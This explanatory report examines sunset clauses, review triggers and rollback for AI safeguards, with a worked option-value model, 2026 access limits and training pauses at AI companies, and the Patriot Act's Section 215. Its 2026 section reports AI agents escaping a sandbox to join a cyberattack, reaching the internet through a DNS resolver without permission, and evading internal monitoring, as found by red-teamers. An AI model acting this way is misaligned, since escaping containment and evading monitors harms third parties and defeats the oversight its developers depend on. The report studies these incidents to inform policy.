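# Temporary and reversible AI safeguards: sunset clauses, review triggers and rollback when protections against different AI risks conflict

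## Why AI safeguards conflict, and what a temporary measure is meant to gain

An AI safeguard is a measure a company or government adopts to lower the risk of serious harm from AI. It may limit who can use a model, require someone to monitor that use, pause training, or confine development to certain organizations. Some safeguards have no end date, while others expire unless someone renews them, or come with a scheduled review and a plan for undoing them. People usually propose temporary safeguards when protecting against one risk makes another worse and nobody can yet say which risk is greater.

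Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend; in the worst case, people lose control of it. Misuse means that people use AI to cause serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Power concentration means that a small group, a company or a state uses AI to gain control that others can no longer check. Fears of misalignment and misuse lead to similar advice, which is to let fewer people use the most capable models, let fewer organizations build them, and monitor both closely. But whoever controls access, development and monitoring gains power as the models improve.

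### One supervised project

The whole conflict between AI safeguards arises within a single measure if the most advanced AI development is merged into one project under government supervision. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with several definitions. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, uses a demanding definition, under which AGI can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people do, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compared a world with one such project in the West to a world with several.

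The merger would reduce racing because the single western project would have no western rival to beat. Competing developers have a reason to move faster than their rivals even at the expense of safety work, and none of them can easily stop when stopping would help most, between AI at human level and AI far beyond it. Less racing would leave more time for safety work, which lowers the risk of misalignment. The merger might also lower the risk of misuse by making it harder to steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model outside the developer's control. A single project has fewer security systems that can fail, and it could draw on the government's best protection.

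The same changes would give the project's controller great power. Rival developers, who have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice, would be gone. So would the commercial pressure to sell the best systems widely and cheaply, which would leave the rest of the world with much weaker AI than the project keeps for itself. The project would also be closer to the government, because a president with limited attention could give more of it to one project than to each of several. Forethought's researchers think this raises the risk of a coup, partly because a lone project could more easily build secret loyalties (hidden dispositions to serve particular people) into its systems without any outside expert finding them. A later Forethought note, *AGI and World Government*, considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government.

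The size of these effects is uncertain. Regulation could temper a race among several companies, and competitors sometimes compete on safety by scrutinizing each other's systems or publishing safety research to look responsible. China might respond to an American merger by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the model weights. A well-designed centralized project, however, could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and its charter could forbid it to lobby politicians or buy media companies. Forethought's researchers doubted that such checks would last. Companies have to behave in certain ways to survive competition, while a project would follow its charter only as a matter of policy. The researchers had seen no plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it became hugely powerful. They called the overall balance "very unclear" but guessed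 that centralization would do more harm than good.

In 2026 Forethought tentatively favored a single AGI project, governed by a coalition of democracies under an interim treaty. It reasoned that a project with at least a short-term monopoly could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. Concentration of power was still among its main hesitations. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes response plans for both the theft of model weights and power grabs from inside the project.

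### Expiry, review and real undoing

A sunset clause ends a law or a power on a set date unless someone with authority renews it. This changes the default, meaning what happens to the measure if nobody acts. Jacob Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that this is the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws, since a legislature can extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. The default matters because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. A sunset clause means that supporters must assemble a majority to keep the law, instead of opponents having to assemble one to repeal it. A commentary in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes this as flipping the burden of proof. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* adds that governments rarely repeal regulations, so adopting a rule with no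 end date is itself a decision that is hard to reverse.

One of the earliest American uses of temporary measures dealt with a similar conflict. An army protects a country from attack, but whoever commands it can use it to oppress the people. The US Constitution therefore bars Congress from funding an army for more than two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton, whose defense of the rule Gersen examines, expected it to make legislators reconsider every two years whether the country still needed the army, and to give the opposition a chance to warn the public at each vote. Gersen accepts the logic but notes that legislators may debate renewals less thoroughly than they would a permanent law, in which case a series of short laws could keep a bad policy in place just as well as a permanent one.

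A review trigger is a date, an event or a measured threshold that obliges a named body to reconsider a measure. A law that requires only a review stays in force if the reviewers do nothing afterwards. In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Kevin Frazier recommends that AI statutes specify from the start how long the trial period lasts, what criteria legislators will use to judge it, what majority can extend the law, and whether an extension leads to another trial or to permanence. If legislators refuse a sunset clause, he recommends that they at least require regular reviews. The American record he cites shows how much depends on the reviewers. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies analyzed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very little, but a later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies found that the agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text 90 percent of the time.

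Rollback means undoing a measure in practice, including its staff, data, equipment and legal effects. A law can expire on paper without being rolled back. The first American bankruptcy statute, passed in 1800, had a five-year limit but allowed proceedings already begun to finish after it expired. This kind of provision, called a savings clause, makes sense in a bankruptcy law because debtors and creditors would otherwise be left with unfinished cases. In a surveillance law, a similar clause can allow the surveillance to continue. Some effects last even without a savings clause. *After the sunset*, an article on what remains of temporary laws, shows that they can keep shaping people's behavior after they expire.

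Letting a single AGI project's mandate expire would roll back very little of what the project had changed. It would still have its chips, engineers, model weights and whatever its models had discovered, and the companies that had closed or merged to make room for it would not reappear. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* treats reversibility as a matter of degree, which depends on whether an effect would fade if people stopped sustaining it and whether they could undo it if they tried. Unlike a merger of whole companies, restricted access to a model scores well on both criteria, because the model's owner can reopen access.

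### The value of keeping a choice open

The economic argument for temporary measures comes from work on nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects with uncertain environmental costs and concluded that, in important cases, the uncertainty itself is a reason for some restraint. Dasgupta (2017), in *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics*, restates their model using a forest that its owner may clear for mining. Clearing it today brings a benefit B. Tomorrow the owner will learn which of two states of the world is true. In one, which has probability p, the standing forest turns out to be valuable, and having cleared it means a loss of L. In the other, cleared land brings a further gain.

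If the owner could restore the forest, clearing today would make sense whenever B is above zero, since bad news tomorrow would only mean replanting. Because the owner cannot restore it, clearing today makes sense only if B is greater than p × L (ignoring any discount for the future). Suppose B is 10, L is 30, the later gain in the good state is 40 and the odds are even. Clearing today is worth 10 − 15 + 20 = 15 on average. Waiting gives up the 10 but lets the owner clear only in the good state, which is worth 20 on average. The term p × L, here 15, is the option value, the extra weight in favor of leaving the forest alone because that keeps the choice open until more is known. The owner does not have to dislike risk for this to hold. It requires only an action that people cannot undo and the prospect of learning something before the next decision.

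"Option value" here means the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists usually call this quasi-option value, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes it from a related measure in the theory of investment. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Even when learning is possible, the gain is not always large. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary values of the forest right.

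An irreversible step can still be justified. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that clearing the forest is worthwhile if the immediate benefit is large enough. They also distinguish learning that depends on acting from learning that doesn't. Biologists can study a forest's plants while it stands, so the information arrives whether or not the owner clears anything. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil offshore. When people can learn only by acting, the case for acting on some scale is stronger.

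With AI, people can make irreversible mistakes both by restricting too little and by restricting too much. A government that doesn't restrict a dangerous model may be unable to recall copies once they spread, and a government that puts all development under one authority may be unable to dissolve that authority once it grows too strong. The OECD describes the same difficulty with climate policy, where people can't recover the money they spend on control or the climate they lose while waiting for better science. Option value therefore supports whichever course people could still correct later, rather than caution about AI or caution about regulating it in general. A temporary safeguard is an attempt to create such a course, giving protection now and letting people decide again once they know more.

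Gersen made the corresponding argument for legislation. He calls temporary laws a form of "staged decisionmaking" and compares them to venture capital, where investors fund a company in rounds and can stop at each one. By the time legislators decide again, they will have more information, and the public, which tends to exaggerate newly recognized dangers, will have had time to calm down. Lobbyists who know they will be back in a few years also have more reason to tell the truth. Gersen concludes that legislators should generally prefer temporary laws for new and poorly understood risks. He advises against them where the first decision is likely to be right, because a sunset then only adds the work of renewal and gives opponents a chance to end a good law.

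Gersen's critics doubt that legislators use the opportunity. Rebecca Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Gersen concedes that lawmakers may ignore what they have learned, so the disagreement is largely about how often they do.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much that point matters. Suppose a safeguard is worth +100 if the danger it addresses is real and −80 if it is not, and the two cases are equally likely. For the single AGI project, +100 could represent the benefit of averting a catastrophe minus the harm from concentrated power, and −80 the harm from concentrated power when there was no catastrophe to avert. One fifth of the gain or loss comes before a review, which reveals whether the danger is real.

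Permanent adoption is worth 10 (half of 100 minus half of 80), and doing nothing is worth 0. On these figures, a government that had to make a permanent choice would narrowly favor adopting the safeguard.

Temporary adoption has the same effects as permanent adoption until the review, and so earns a fifth of 10, which is 2. After the review, 80 is still at stake if the danger is real and −64 if it is not. Let q be the chance that a needed measure lapses anyway. The later benefit is then half of 80 × (1 − q), or 40 − 40q. Let r be the chance that an unneeded measure really ends, in the sense of a rollback and not merely an expiry on paper. The later harm is half of 64 × (1 − r), or 32 − 32r. Adding the early 2 and the later benefit, and subtracting the later harm, gives

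10 + 32r − 40q.

Another option is to wait and adopt the safeguard only if the review shows that the danger is real. Waiting gains nothing before the review and avoids all harm if the danger is not real. If the danger is real, waiting gains the remaining 80, provided the safeguard can still be adopted by then. If the chance of that is a, waiting is worth half of 80 × a, or 40a.

| r (unneeded measure ends) | q (needed measure lapses) | Value of temporary adoption | Waiting is better if a is above |
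|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | no possible value |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −3.6 | 0 |

With a flawless process, temporary adoption is worth 42, more than four times as much as permanent adoption. Perfectly safe waiting is worth 40, which is 2 points less because the safeguard adds value before the review. If unneeded measures end only half the time and needed measures lapse one time in ten, the value of temporary adoption drops to 22, still well above the 10 for permanent adoption. If unneeded measures end only one time in ten, with the same lapse rate, temporary adoption is slightly worse than permanent adoption. A sunset clause improves on permanence only when r, the chance that an unneeded measure ends, is more than 1.25 times q, the chance that a needed one lapses. A legislature that often drops measures it needs and usually keeps those it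 doesn't need would do better to adopt nothing.

The value of *a* depends on the risk. A government can usually restrict access to a model later if no one has published or stolen the weights, but it cannot recall weights that have spread. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* warns that delay often shrinks the benefit gradually and sometimes eliminates it. Governments can also raise *a* by building their own expertise and legal powers in advance, a strategy that LawAI, a research organization, calls "radical optionality".

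The value of a temporary measure depends as much on the probability that the danger is real as on the review process. If that probability were nine in ten, permanent adoption would be worth 82 and a flawless review would add only 6.4, while each lapse of a needed measure would do far more harm than before. Gersen's advice against sunsets for decisions that are probably right follows from this. If the probability were four in ten, permanent adoption would be worth −8, and temporary adoption would be better than nothing only if r exceeded about 0.21, even with q at zero. This matters because an end date may win votes for a measure that legislators would reject as permanent. If the measure then hardly ever ends, the end date will have led them to accept something they had good reason to refuse.

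### Where the example is too kind

Real reviews seldom reveal the truth. Suppose that the review is right with probability s, whatever the truth is, and that the legislature follows it. Then r equals s, q equals 1 − s, and temporary adoption is worth 72s − 30. This value is 24 if the review is right three times in four, but only 6 if it is right half the time. Permanent adoption is worth 10, so a sunset clause is better only if the review is right at least 56 percent of the time. That accuracy is hard to achieve with AI, because if a year of restricted access passes without a disaster, the restriction may have prevented one, or there may have been nothing to prevent.

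Waiting may also be less attractive in practice than in the example, where people learn the truth whether or not anyone adopts the safeguard. If they could learn only by trying the safeguard, as the oil company learns by drilling, a government that waited would know no more in the second period than in the first. Adopting the safeguard then would be worth 8 at most, and a trial would be much more attractive. But Gersen describes a weakness in trials of laws. Companies that expect a rule to expire may put off costly changes until it does, and legislators will then see a weak response and drop a rule that would have worked had it been permanent. Gersen thinks that temporary laws produce better information when the knowledge comes from outside the trial, such as from scientific research that advances in the meantime.

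Harm in the first period may be permanent. In the example, an unneeded safeguard does 16 points of harm before the review, and a rollback cancels the rest. If the first period does further damage worth h that no rollback can repair, the value of temporary adoption falls by h/2. When h is above 4, even the flawless version does worse than safe waiting. The permanent damage from data that an agency has collected on people, or from a lead that a favored company has gained over its rivals, could easily exceed 4 points.

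A deeper problem is that r depends on the safeguard itself, whereas the example treats it as a fixed property of the legislature. A safeguard that concentrates power is harder to end because it strengthens the people who would lose by its ending, and they may also control the information that reaches the review. Forethought doubts that anything would hold a single AGI project to its checks once it was powerful enough. If that doubt is right, r could fall close to zero in the case where a high r matters most. This should be less of a problem for restrictions that leave power spread among several companies, courts and agencies.

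Existing research gives only a rough idea of either number. Gersen found no fixed pattern in American legislation. Congress renewed a tax credit for hiring certain workers, and made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that it had little or no influence on hiring, but it let a tax exclusion for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992 and a ban on certain assault weapons expire in 2004. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the process and concludes that renewal depends on the permanent policy to which the law would revert, and on whether certain key legislators can accept it, rather than on the temporary policy itself. If that is right, r and q may have little to do with whether a danger was real. After Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive sunset laws in 1976, about half the American states adopted some version, but several later repealed theirs. The Archbridge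 Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* describes the research on their effectiveness as mixed.

Much of this evidence concerns tax breaks and ordinary agencies. A safeguard against catastrophe is different because its supporters can always point to the disaster that might follow if it lapsed, and its opponents often cannot see the information they would need to answer that argument. How large are r and q in practice for such safeguards?

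## Restricted models and paused training at AI companies in 2026

The most recent evidence comes from AI companies, which restricted or paused work on their most capable models several times in 2026. A company loses sales while it withholds a model and falls behind its rivals while it pauses training, so it has a strong reason to end a restriction whether or not the restriction is still needed. In the terms of the worked example, r should be high for such measures, and the concern is q.

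### Selected access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. The organizations were to use it to secure their software under a program called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped, putting it about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear whether the model was better at finding flaws in practice.

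The measure was meant to give defenders a head start. A model that can find a way into a computer system helps attackers, but it also helps the people who maintain the system fix the flaw, so it matters who gets the model first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a period in which defenders have an advantage that may not last.

On June 9, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the new model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had narrowed the restriction from a whole model to the requests it considered dangerous.

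According to *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control of AI, the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding access to Project Glasswing and imposed export controls on Fable 5 that took the model off the market altogether. It accepted Fable 5 only after long negotiations, in which Anthropic had to demonstrate its classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. It also told OpenAI to hold back a series of models. No law set out how officials should make these decisions. The companies complied partly because they feared stricter measures and partly because their own products alarmed them.

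Once Fable 5 was on sale, outsiders could test its safeguards by trying to get around them. They had no comparable way to judge the original restriction, since only the selected organizations could use the model, and they depended on what those organizations and Anthropic chose to publish.

### How long the head start lasts

An access restriction prevents misuse only while attackers cannot get the same capability elsewhere. On October 16, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) how long it takes for that capability to reach open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Developers can train these models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can train the refusals out.

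Open-weight models would match Mythos Preview around October or November 2026 if they took the usual six to seven months from April. From about then, a criminal whom Anthropic had turned away could use a free model instead, and continuing the restriction would mainly have kept out honest users, including people outside the selected group who were trying to protect software. Open-weight models may need longer than usual to catch up if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws.

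Closed models can catch up sooner. On September 1, about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could discover previously unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI now also had to decide whom to trust with such a model, and either company's restrictions would do little if the other was careless.

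The restriction's protection against misuse therefore expires when rivals catch up. Anthropic can lift the restriction earlier, but it cannot extend the protection. A review that takes eight months would come too late to affect misuse, whatever it concluded. Little is lost when the capability spreads if defenders have repaired the flaws by then; otherwise, the restriction has only postponed the attacks.

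### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They had broken out of a sandbox, a testing environment meant to isolate them. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. The pause lasted two weeks and covered the latest models it intended to release. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until it had "more evidence of alignment". OpenAI set no numerical threshold or date for meeting this condition.

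One of the new rules was a small review trigger that pauses work by default. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Most reviews instead leave things as they are when there is doubt. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

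On September 20 an agent working on a search task again reached the internet without permission. It had access to a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), the company promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and making further attempts to break the system. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes a looser condition, that OpenAI would resume "only when we are confident" in its additional safeguards. The company also expected that it would have to pause again as new problems emerged.

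OpenAI decided for itself that it had met the condition. It resumed training on October 1 but did not tell the public until October 23, three weeks later, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports.

Outsiders learned more about the monitoring than about the decision to resume. On October 22, METR, an independent AI evaluator, published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). Two researchers, one from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research, had tested the monitoring for three weeks with deep access. They found several ways an agent could avoid it, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored at all when the testing began. In August, OpenAI had said that its earlier monitoring concentrated on work that included frontier reinforcement learning runs. Unless the two accounts refer to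 different runs, the researchers corrected OpenAI's description of its own safeguards. But they examined the system as it stood on July 21, so their findings don't show whether resuming on October 1 was too early.

OpenAI replaced the pause with narrower, lasting rules, just as narrower restrictions replaced the broad one on Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes frontier training that runs without live internet access, and a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. A model also has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

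These events provide a little evidence about q. OpenAI ended its first pause believing that it had fixed the main weaknesses, but within about two months an agent had found another. Kahn concluded that the August improvements had been insufficient. The second escape did little known harm, but it may have involved more than is known. Transluce, an independent research firm, found signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

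### Anthropic's delay

When OpenAI described its first pause in August, Anthropic held that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. But on November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the delay.

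Anthropic also announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found inadequate for more capable models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable. All these measures were still in force in early December, so it is too early to judge how they will end.

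| Measure | What ends it | If the company makes no decision |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits on Mythos Preview | Anthropic opens access or releases an equivalent model | Continues |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI is satisfied with its fixes and tests | Continues |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | January arrives and Anthropic is satisfied with its progress | Continues |
| Anthropic's release pause | Anthropic is satisfied with its classifiers | Continues |
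| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days pass | Lapses |

Most of these defaults are cautious on paper. Defaults matter in a legislature because bills are hard to pass, but a company's managers can end a pause, extend it or rewrite its conditions whenever they agree to. Anthropic's training run will start in January at the earliest, and Anthropic's own people will judge whether there has been enough progress by then. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning of a further delay "if we are not satisfied" with that progress.

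Companies keep this discretion even when they use measured thresholds. OpenAI defined the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety rules, ran the tests, concluded that Astra had reached that level and chose the safeguards for releasing it.

Outsiders will also find it hard to confirm that a training delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture to whom Anthropic has given "employee-like access" are a better check, because they could see whether a run had started. The terms of their access would determine whether they could tell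 the public.

### What six weeks of delay achieves

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The forecasters modeled a pretraining run that starts six weeks late while other research and development continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The result is plausible because researchers who keep working during those six weeks can use what they learn to improve the postponed run.

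In the same model, the 14-day wait has a larger effect. If Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A company that uses each model to help build the next would lose time at every step. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Lifland projects that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. His projection generously assumes that the requirement begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. These estimates are medians of wide ranges.

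Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far it set Anthropic back against its competitors, and a delay can set one company back a long way while hardly slowing the arrival of dangerous AI. But the forecast doesn't account for the delay's stated purpose, which was to work on security. Six weeks of that work could prevent theft of the weights and so preserve the option to restrict access later, which may be worth more than a few days.

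### Who chooses the users

Restricting a model to selected organizations also gives them an advantage over others. A company in Project Glasswing could look for flaws in its software months before a competitor without access. Anthropic chose the first organizations, and the administration then prevented it from choosing more. Both may have had good reasons, but excluded organizations had no legal procedure for learning what they were.

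A company that restricts a model can still use it, so while Anthropic holds back new models, its staff may be working with better AI than anyone outside can buy. This is one of the effects Forethought feared from a single AGI project. Anthropic has reduced this advantage somewhat, though without giving outsiders access. Amodei mentioned that it had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and the 14-day wait delays the use of new models in capabilities research.

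*Locked Down* predicts that control will move further toward the government. An executive order on AI and cybersecurity assigns the US National Security Agency to decide which models raise national security concerns. The government would see these models before anyone else and would have four weeks to consider their release. The essay argues that officials could hold models back without banning them, by taking longer over their tests. It predicts that new restrictions will begin as overreach, soften after protests and then remain in the weaker form. That would make r considerably lower for restrictions involving the government than for those a company adopts alone. However, the administration did relent over Fable 5, and the later stages of this account are forecasts.

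The selected users of a restricted model normally lose their advantage once others have a model as good. The essay warns that a government could prevent this by using the most advanced AI to watch competing developers, monitor the use of chips and widen its own lead. A government worried about misuse would have a defensible reason to do so, since suppressing open-weight models would also prolong the protection that restricted access provides. The restriction would then no longer become obsolete as rivals caught up, and those with access would keep their advantage for as long as it stayed in place.

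### Company discretion and outside checks

The companies' first argument for deciding such matters themselves is that they can act quickly. OpenAI could stop its training within days of an escape, without waiting for a law. The federal government showed little interest in ordering pauses. Condon quotes President Trump as saying, in the week of OpenAI's second pause, that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". In 2026 the realistic alternative to a voluntary pause was often no pause. OpenAI has promised to develop industry standards "with or without government support".

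In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that one company's restraint can spread to others. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He thinks a complete halt to AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can build it safely.

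A further argument is that nobody yet knows how to write a precise condition for resuming training. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an aspiration for AI, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. Someone therefore has to judge when to resume, and a developer's staff know its systems best.

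Lifland accepts that contested judgments are unavoidable, but he still thinks the government should be able to block models. He sees "many huge problems" with that power, but doesn't trust companies to weigh the public's risks accurately against their own benefits. Companies face considerable commercial pressure. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 after a public offering that raised $81 billion. Its new shareholders have an interest in a short release pause.

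In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to leading by example. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so persuading others to copy them would not be enough. A company has more influence when it is ahead, but staying ahead pushes its rivals to go faster. Amodei acknowledges this tension but believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

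Amodei and Lifland both support laws that require outside testing and embedded evaluators. Both would also let the government block releases and internal training through a defined administrative process. They differ over what to do first. Amodei would slow development without stopping it, whereas Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

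Outside evaluators could check a company's decisions without handing them to the government. Anthropic currently gives evaluators access voluntarily and keeps the power to stop or restart training. A law could make that access compulsory. *Locked Down* favors giving outside investigators the power to demand evidence, as the American agency that investigates transport accidents can, even if they cannot regulate. It also gives a reason to build up independent evaluators early. Once the important information about AI models is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to decide what to restrict, and outsiders cannot prove them wrong.

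## Telephone records under the Patriot Act, 2001 to 2020

Congress adopted Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance power, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It had an expiry date from the start, and Congress renewed it nine times before it lapsed in March 2020. From 2006 to 2015 the government relied on it to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. This collection was classified, and until June 2013 the public and many of the legislators who voted on the renewals did not know about it.

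### A broad power with an end date

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, sets rules for gathering foreign intelligence inside the United States. Agencies take their requests to a special court, which sits in secret and normally hears only the government's side. Before 2001, agencies could use FISA to get business records from only four kinds of company: common carriers (such as airlines), hotels, storage facilities and vehicle rental firms. They also had to give specific facts suggesting that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 of the Patriot Act removed both limits (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). Investigators could now demand "any tangible thing" from anyone, and they had only to state that they wanted it for an investigation into foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage.

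The end date was a compromise. Nine days after the attacks, the law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that any emergency legislation should lapse after two years, with a bipartisan commission studying the underlying questions in the meantime. Attorney General John Ashcroft objected that nobody could guarantee that terrorism would "sunset in two years". He hoped for no end date, or perhaps one after five years. Congress chose the end of 2005. According to *Sunsetting Judicial Opinions* (Katyal, 2004), the House majority leader, Dick Armey, estimated that much of the House's support for the bill depended on the sunset. Senator Paul Wellstone was troubled by the bill but found the clause reassuring.

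The sunset clause covered only parts of the Patriot Act. Ramasastry (2005), in *The Important But Flawed USA Patriot Act*, counted sixteen provisions due to expire on December 31, 2005.

### Nine renewals

Liu lists the public laws for eight renewals. Lynch (2017), in *The Virtue of Sunsets?*, mentions one more, a second short extension in early 2006.

| Enacted | New expiry date | What changed besides the date |
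|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | February 3, 2006 | Nothing |
| Early 2006 | A date in March 2006 | Nothing |
| March 2006 | December 31, 2009 | Records had to be "relevant" to an investigation; recipients could challenge orders |
| December 2009 | February 28, 2010 | Nothing |
| February 2010 | February 28, 2011 | Nothing |
| February 2011 | May 27, 2011 | Nothing |
| May 2011 | June 1, 2015 | Nothing |
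| June 2015 | December 15, 2019 | Ban on bulk collection; a narrower power over phone records |
| Late 2019 | March 15, 2020 | Nothing |

Seven of the nine renewals changed only the expiration date. Most of the short ones passed because the House and Senate had not agreed on anything longer. In May 2011 the Senate put the extension in an unrelated small-business bill, and the House passed it about four hours before the deadline. President Obama was abroad, so a machine signed the bill for him, the first time an American law had been signed that way. The House voted at least seven times that year on whether to keep the expiring powers.

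In the March 2006 renewal, its first full review of the law, Congress made fourteen of the sixteen temporary Patriot Act provisions permanent. It kept end dates on Section 215 and on a provision for "roving" wiretaps, which follow a target from phone to phone. It also kept one on a "lone wolf" provision from a 2004 law, which allowed surveillance of a foreign terrorism suspect without evidence of a link to any group or government.

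Congress also tightened Section 215. Investigators now had to show reasonable grounds to believe that the records they wanted were relevant to an investigation, and a senior FBI official had to approve requests for sensitive records such as library loans, tax returns and medical files. Congress rejected proposals to narrow the law further.

### The program that legislators could not see

The National Security Agency (NSA) had been collecting American phone records in bulk since late 2001, on the president's authority alone. The records showed the phone numbers, date, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. In 2005 and early 2006, while Congress debated how to limit Section 215, government lawyers were working out how to use the same section as the legal basis for this collection. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted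 under Section 215* (2014) describes this sequence. Because the program was secret, the public debate over renewal did not address the executive branch's intended use of the section.

The government applied to the FISA court in May 2006, about two months after the president signed the renewal. Congress had added a requirement in the renewal that records be "relevant", which was meant as a limit, but the government's lawyers used it to argue for collecting everything. They said the complete set of records was relevant because investigators did not know which calls were the terrorists', and the NSA's method of finding them worked only on the complete set. In their memorandum, the lawyers didn't mention that the statute allowed only the FBI, not the NSA, to receive records. They also left out another law that forbids phone companies to share customer records with the government except in listed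 circumstances, none of which applied.

A judge approved the application on May 24, one day after the date on the memorandum. The ten-page order came with no opinion explaining it, and the court did not write a legal justification of the phone program until August 2013.

An NSA analyst could search the database only from a "seed", a phone number that a designated official had reasonable grounds to associate with terrorism. The analyst could then retrieve the numbers in contact with the seed, the numbers in contact with those, and the numbers one step further out. If every number had been in contact with 100 others, three steps would have reached about a million numbers.

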